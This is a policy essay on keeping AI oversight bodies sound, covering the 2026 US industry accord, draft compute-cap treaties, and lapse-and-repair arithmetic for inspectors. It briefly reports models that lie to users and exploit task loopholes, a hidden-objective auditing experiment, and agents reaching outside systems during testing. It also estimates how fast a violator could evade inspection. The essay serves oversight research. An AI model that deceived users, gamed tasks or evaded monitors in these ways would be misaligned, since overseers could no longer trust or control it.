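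On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee supervise all of this work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

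Under Biden, the companies had agreed to share details of their models with government testers. The accord still aims for safe models but leaves much of the checking to auditors the companies choose, the same arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat. The government did not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will develop standards together. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

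On 3 December officials and the companies agreed that the companies would hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may therefore start work before those standards exist. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the January date.

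The government may add its own checks. Trump has set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who must report to him within 120 days. They are considering whether companies should have a legal duty to report hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Scott Kupor, one of the force's vice chairs, suggested an arrangement that would remove the accord's main weakness. Auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify the results and take enforcement action (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

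### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. These evaluators would resemble the inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at reactors, who see problems that a visitor would miss. A reactor's owner can't send its inspectors away. The AI companies, however, can limit the evaluators' access or dispense with them, according to the November report in La Nación.

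Removing these evaluators could warn the public, as Weinberg thought expelling nuclear inspectors would, but only if people knew who the evaluators were, what access they had and when it ended. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish these details now without revealing technical secrets.

### What three years can show

The American centre's record is good evidence that a new administration can redirect an oversight body within months if ministers created it and no law protects it. This fits Lewis's finding that agencies are at greater risk when their founders' opponents take power. Another reversal is possible, since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and have promised to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

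The steadier records of the British and European bodies are much weaker evidence. If each had a 10% chance every year of losing its purpose, there would still be about a 53% chance that both kept theirs for three years. They are too young for a generation of experts to have retired, and their staff have had little time to grow close to the companies. They have also worked while AI was constantly in the news, so their growth is no guide to how they would fare after 20 quiet years.

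It is easier to test whether an oversight body is competent than whether it will stay true to its mission. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. A government could test its own institute this way every year, using a model with a flaw unknown to the institute's staff, and would learn within weeks whether they had the skill and access to find it.

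## Keeping the custodians of an AI settlement sound for decades

The British institute and the American centre each answer to one government, and the AI Office answers to the EU. The custodian of an AI settlement, meaning the institution that upholds it, would have to satisfy rival states for decades. Nobody has built such an institution, so the discussion has to start with arithmetic.

### Survival, lapses and repair

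Suppose a custodian either works or fails for good. If its chance of failure is 2% a year, it has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years (0.98^50). The chance of lasting that long rises to 61% if the failure rate is 1% a year, and to 95% if it is 0.1%.

Guardians often stop working for a while and then recover, so survival matters less as a goal than it appears from these figures. Suppose a custodian works properly for 20 years on average before it lapses, and its members then take five years to notice and repair the damage. It is sound 80% of the time and lapses about twice in 50 years. Its chance of going 50 years without a lapse is only about 8%.

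A state or company that wants to break the rules cannot make much use of a lapse shorter than the time it needs. Suppose a violator needs three years, and compare two ways of improving the custodian:

| | Sound years between lapses | Length of each lapse | Share of time sound | Lapses in 50 years | Lapses long enough to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original custodian | 20 | 5 years | 80% | about 2 | about 2 |
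| Half as many lapses | 40 | 5 years | 89% | about 1 | about 1 |
| Lapses half as long | 20 | 2.5 years | 89% | about 2 | none |

Both improvements increase the share of time the custodian is sound by the same amount, but only shortening the lapses keeps the violator from exploiting them. Real lapses vary in length, however, and if they vary widely around an average of two and a half years, about 30% might still last more than three. A low average is therefore not enough, and a custodian needs a firm limit on how long any lapse can last.

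Closing a custodian openly could do less harm than a long lapse, because its members would know at once and could replace it within months.

### How long a violator needs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed draft treaty. The researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, want to halt progress towards AI much more capable than people at every mental task. Their draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer does. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that. The draft also bans clusters more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored sites.

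An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP a second. At full speed, 16 hidden chips would need two years to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP, and 100 would need four months. A site with 10,000 chips that had just expelled its inspectors would reach it in 28 hours. Real runs are slower, and Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low, so passing it is not dangerous in itself. A run 1,000 times larger would take 100,000 chips about four months at full speed.

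A violator without a suitable building needs longer. Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A state that already had the chips might therefore need eight months to build the data centre and complete the larger run. A custodian that lapsed for five years at a time would offer little protection against such a state, and cutting the lapses to two and a half years would hardly help.

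A settlement can also be designed so that a violator needs more time to succeed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if states scrapped their AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. A five-year lapse by the custodian would then probably do no lasting harm. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, relying instead on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules. Governments are more likely to accept that choice, but it requires a custodian that almost never lapses for more than a few months.

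### What differs from nuclear guardians

**Technical change is faster in AI than in nuclear weapons.** The amount of plutonium in a bomb does not shrink each year, but the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. To give the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to five chips after one year and to less than one after three. Sudden discoveries could weaken the limit even faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Their draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient.

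A lapse in that research ban would do permanent damage. Five years of progress at the old rate would cut the computing a violator needs by a factor of 243, and researchers would keep that knowledge after the custodian was repaired. The lapse-and-repair model is too optimistic here because it assumes that repair restores the original protection.

**The industry is small and rich.** Any one of its few companies can afford to fight a rule alone. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned in November 2026 that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

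**Pay gaps are wide.** If an AI company would pay an inspector $1 million a year more than the custodian does, she gives up $10 million by spending ten years in public service. Few people could do the work, too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, so a custodian's 300 inspectors of similar skill would equal 6% of that number.

**Inspectors would rely on tools built by those they inspect.** Inspectors cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. Scher and colleagues hope for tamper-resistant monitoring on the chip itself, but chip companies would have to design it, and only a few can. Remote checks are at an early stage, and owners could avoid some of them by not updating the chips' software. China would have good reason to distrust an American monitoring chip, because the Americans hid antennas in UNSCOM's relay stations in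 Iraq. Laboratories in both countries could take apart a random sample of the chips, but they might miss a flaw built into the design.

An AI custodian would also have to watch models during development, not just the finished products. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the year's main incidents of AI agents reaching outside systems all happened during testing, before customers had the models.

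### What the proposals provide

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China form an executive council that other powers could join. Below it, a technical body under a director-general counts chips, checks training runs and classifies research. The council members fund this body through assessed contributions. The director-general serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the council can recall her.

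The council can act only by consensus, so neither country could remove a director-general alone, as the United States might have wished to do at the OPCW in 2002. But appointments and budgets also need consensus, so either country could leave the post vacant or the budget unpassed, and a director-general who wanted a second term would have to please both. A better rule would keep last year's budget in force until the members agreed on a new one, and let a deputy serve during a vacancy.

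The same requirement weakens the draft's most intrusive tool, the challenge inspection, which gives inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours. The council must approve each one unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The two countries would still have inspectors at every declared training run above 10^22 FLOP, with the power to refuse permission, and their own intelligence services, but an undeclared site in either country would be much harder to inspect.

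The two powers would also supply the inspectors who approve training runs and the auditors in high-risk organisations, and the inspected state would have a say in who carries out challenge inspections. The draft's articles on governance and inspection set no rules for inspectors' pay or later jobs, which is a serious omission given the pay gap.

Other members have a further reason to hesitate before declaring their data centres. The technical body must pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing unfiltered, and the draft allows members to attack AI hardware as a last resort. A declaration would therefore give the data centres' locations to the two states best able to bomb them. Iran made a similar complaint in 2025, when the IAEA's board asked for the locations of its uranium.

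The proposals differ most on how long an agreement should last:

| | Duration | Notice for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Unlimited, with a review every three years | 12 months |
| Finke | Five years, then a possible two-year extension | 4 months |

Finke wants the members to found an organisation during the first five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would cover preparations against AI beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions or an extension, the agreement would end. Finke acknowledges that a fixed end date would give companies time to prepare for a race and an occasion to lobby. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, is a discouraging precedent. The two countries extended it in 2021, two days before it was due to expire.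 Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since lapsed.

A five-year life would also make recruitment harder, because few engineers would leave a company for an organisation that might close before they had finished learning the job. But states may refuse to sign an agreement with no end date, so a sensible compromise would be to review the agreement regularly and let it continue unless they decide to end it.

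Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal so that, if a country outside the agreement was catching up, members could build a data centre in time to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues worry about the departing member, so they want a year to see it hand over or disable its large clusters, and would still allow action against it afterwards. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) requires six months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind the decision. None of these periods would restrain a state that expelled its inspectors on the first day.

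Governments have so far proposed much less. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president and Norway's prime minister published a call, endorsed by 22 leaders, for UN members to explore creating an institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models pass certain levels of ability. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and that governments would still have to negotiate the details. By late October more than 30 leaders had backed the call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). That month about 400 scientists called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*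 (2026).

In November France gathered support for the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which accepts that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Later that month UN Secretary-General Guterres asked member states to agree a framework with independent oversight by 2027 (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*).

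China has gone furthest in creating an organisation. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, and eight more soon joined. It stands outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). It was still settling its leadership and governance at its launch (SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026)). According to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn, the founding agreement promises cooperation to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. These aims describe a forum for cooperation, but with a building and staff it could acquire inspection powers later, as the OPCW acquired the power to assign blame. However, the United States is unlikely to accept inspectors from a body that Beijing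 founded.

Countries without frontier companies still have some power over such companies. President Macron of France proposed making acceptance of the Paris principles a condition of access to markets. A custodian backed by enough large markets could then punish a company without the consent of Washington or Beijing, though this would not stop a government's secret project.

### Could an AI system keep an institution's goals fixed?

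*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) proposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the mental work people do, could solve much of the problem of drift. According to the authors' summary, AGI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of goals perfectly, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those goals competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

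Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a mechanism in which the founders write a constitution, train an AI that understands it and aims to enforce it, and give that AI the power to do so. They store copies of the AI's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in several places so that no single attack can destroy them all. When later versions learn new things, the institution reloads the original to check that those versions still hold to the constitution.

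Using a stored AI as custodian would remove several causes of decline. The custodian would not retire, and no company could hire it away. The institution could also ask the original AI how it would have judged a new case, whereas an official today can't ask the drafters of a 1968 treaty.

The argument depends on developers being able to give an AI the intended goal. Scher and colleagues point out that current models sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. Checking successors is also harder than comparing two files, because a copy frozen in 2035 might not understand the AI designs of 2060 well enough to judge them, and a copy allowed to study them might change its values as it learned.

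Even perfect preservation of the constitution preserves its mistakes, which in the lapse-and-repair model are lapses that nobody ever repairs. The original AI can detect that a successor has departed from the constitution, but not that the founders wrote a bad one. If an AI had faithfully enforced TEPCO's 2002 estimate of the highest tsunami, Fukushima Daiichi would still have flooded.

Suppose the founders have a 95% chance of getting the AI custodian's goal right. The custodian then has a 95% chance of being sound for all 50 years and a 5% chance of being unsound for all 50. On average, it is sound 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the human custodian. But nobody yet has good grounds for claiming 95%. An AI with the power to stop governments could also do far more harm through a wrong goal than a lax inspectorate does by missing a violation.

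Extra copies of an AI custodian protect against bombs but not against flaws the copies share. Five copies given the same evidence will all fall for the same trick, much as two inspectorates that rely on the same faulty data will make the same mistake.

An AI custodian would also concentrate power. Whoever wrote its constitution would rule people not yet born, and anyone who could secretly alter it would gain the same power. A more basic problem is that under a treaty like that of Scher and colleagues, which aims to stop development before AGI exists, the members would have to build the kind of system they had banned in order to enforce the ban.

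An AI settlement may need to loosen as safety research succeeds, or tighten as training gets cheaper. If the AI enforcing it accepts any change that members make by the agreed procedure, it offers little protection against members who have all come to share the industry's view. If it refuses such changes, no government has authority over it. The AI could instead enforce only the procedure, for example by refusing to recognise a change until a notice period has passed. That would be useful, but ordinary courts can do much the same with less danger.

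Present AI could more safely do a smaller job, which is to help an agency notice when its inspectors' standards drift. Each year, the agency could give an unaltered model and its inspectors the same kind of anonymous case files and compare their judgements. If the inspectors agreed with the model 80% of the time in 2030 but were more lenient than it in most disputed cases by 2040, managers would have a reason to ask why. People would still decide what the difference meant. The model need not be right, because it only has to stay the same for a change in the inspectors to show. The cases would have to be comparable from year to year and unpublished, because a model trained on public documents may have learned the outcomes of famous ones.

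### One custodian, device by device

If the technical body in the draft treaty had 300 inspectors watching a million chips in 200 data centres, some of the methods that work elsewhere would suit it better than others.

Repeat checks by randomly chosen inspectors, as in Gujarat, would transfer well to counting chips. If someone had removed 1% of the chips, an inspector who checked 300 serial numbers at random would have about a 95% chance of finding a missing one. But if only 100 chips were missing, her chance would be about 3%, and those chips could reach the treaty's limit in four months. Detecting small thefts therefore requires automatic counting, which brings back the problem of who makes the counter. Random assignment would also conflict with a state's right to refuse inspectors. A state could instead be allowed to strike a tenth of the names from the list each year, and a lottery could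 choose from the rest.

Duplicate inspections would work unusually well, because American and Chinese inspectors have different employers and data and strongly want to catch each other. They would fail where both governments wanted the same breach, such as a higher limit for their own companies. Inspectors from a third group of countries, with their own budget, would make such a breach harder.

Bustani's dismissal as head of the OPCW suggests two protections for the head of the custodian body. A single seven-year term would remove the need to campaign for renewal, and the head could stay in office until a tribunal decided whether misconduct justified removal. These protections would cost little, but a powerful state could still ignore the tribunal.

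Cooling-off rules would do little to counter such large salaries, so the custodian would have to pay more. An extra $500,000 a year for each of 300 inspectors would cost $150 million a year. That is about 5% of the price of one large cluster, since 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion at the price Scher and colleagues give. Members could easily afford this, though their own civil servants might resent it. A limit on length of service might do less harm here than at the IAEA, because technical knowledge goes out of date faster, but the custodian would still lose scarce experts.

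A public seat would work poorly here because outsiders could not see the most sensitive files. Whistleblowers could partly fill the gap, and the draft offers them asylum and protection from retaliation. If 200 people knew of a secret project and each had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 87%. The true figure would be lower, since a government would choose loyal staff and watch them.

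The yearly signed assessment would be much more useful if combined with drills. Twice a year, members could secretly set up a forbidden cluster or falsify a training record to test whether the inspectors find it. They would first have to deposit a sealed description with a neutral party, so that nobody could later pass off a real violation as a drill. If each drill had an 80% chance of exposing a custodian that had stopped working, members would learn of a lapse after about four and a half months on average.

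Repair might still take a year, which is too long if a violator needs eight months, so the custodian needs a rule for what happens in the meantime. Under the draft, larger training runs need written approval from inspectors on site, so lawful runs would stop if the inspectors left. Scher and colleagues also mention chips that work only while several countries keep renewing their licences. If the renewals lapsed, even a government willing to break the law could not use those chips for dangerous training.

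The licences would be the most useful device for this custodian, but the least tested. They depend on locks that nobody can remove, and on governments letting a rival help decide whether their computers run. Finke assumes such a system will not be available. If it were, a dispute over the custodian's budget could shut down a hospital's AI along with a forbidden training run, so members would have to limit the locks to the largest clusters and keep licence renewal separate from other disputes.
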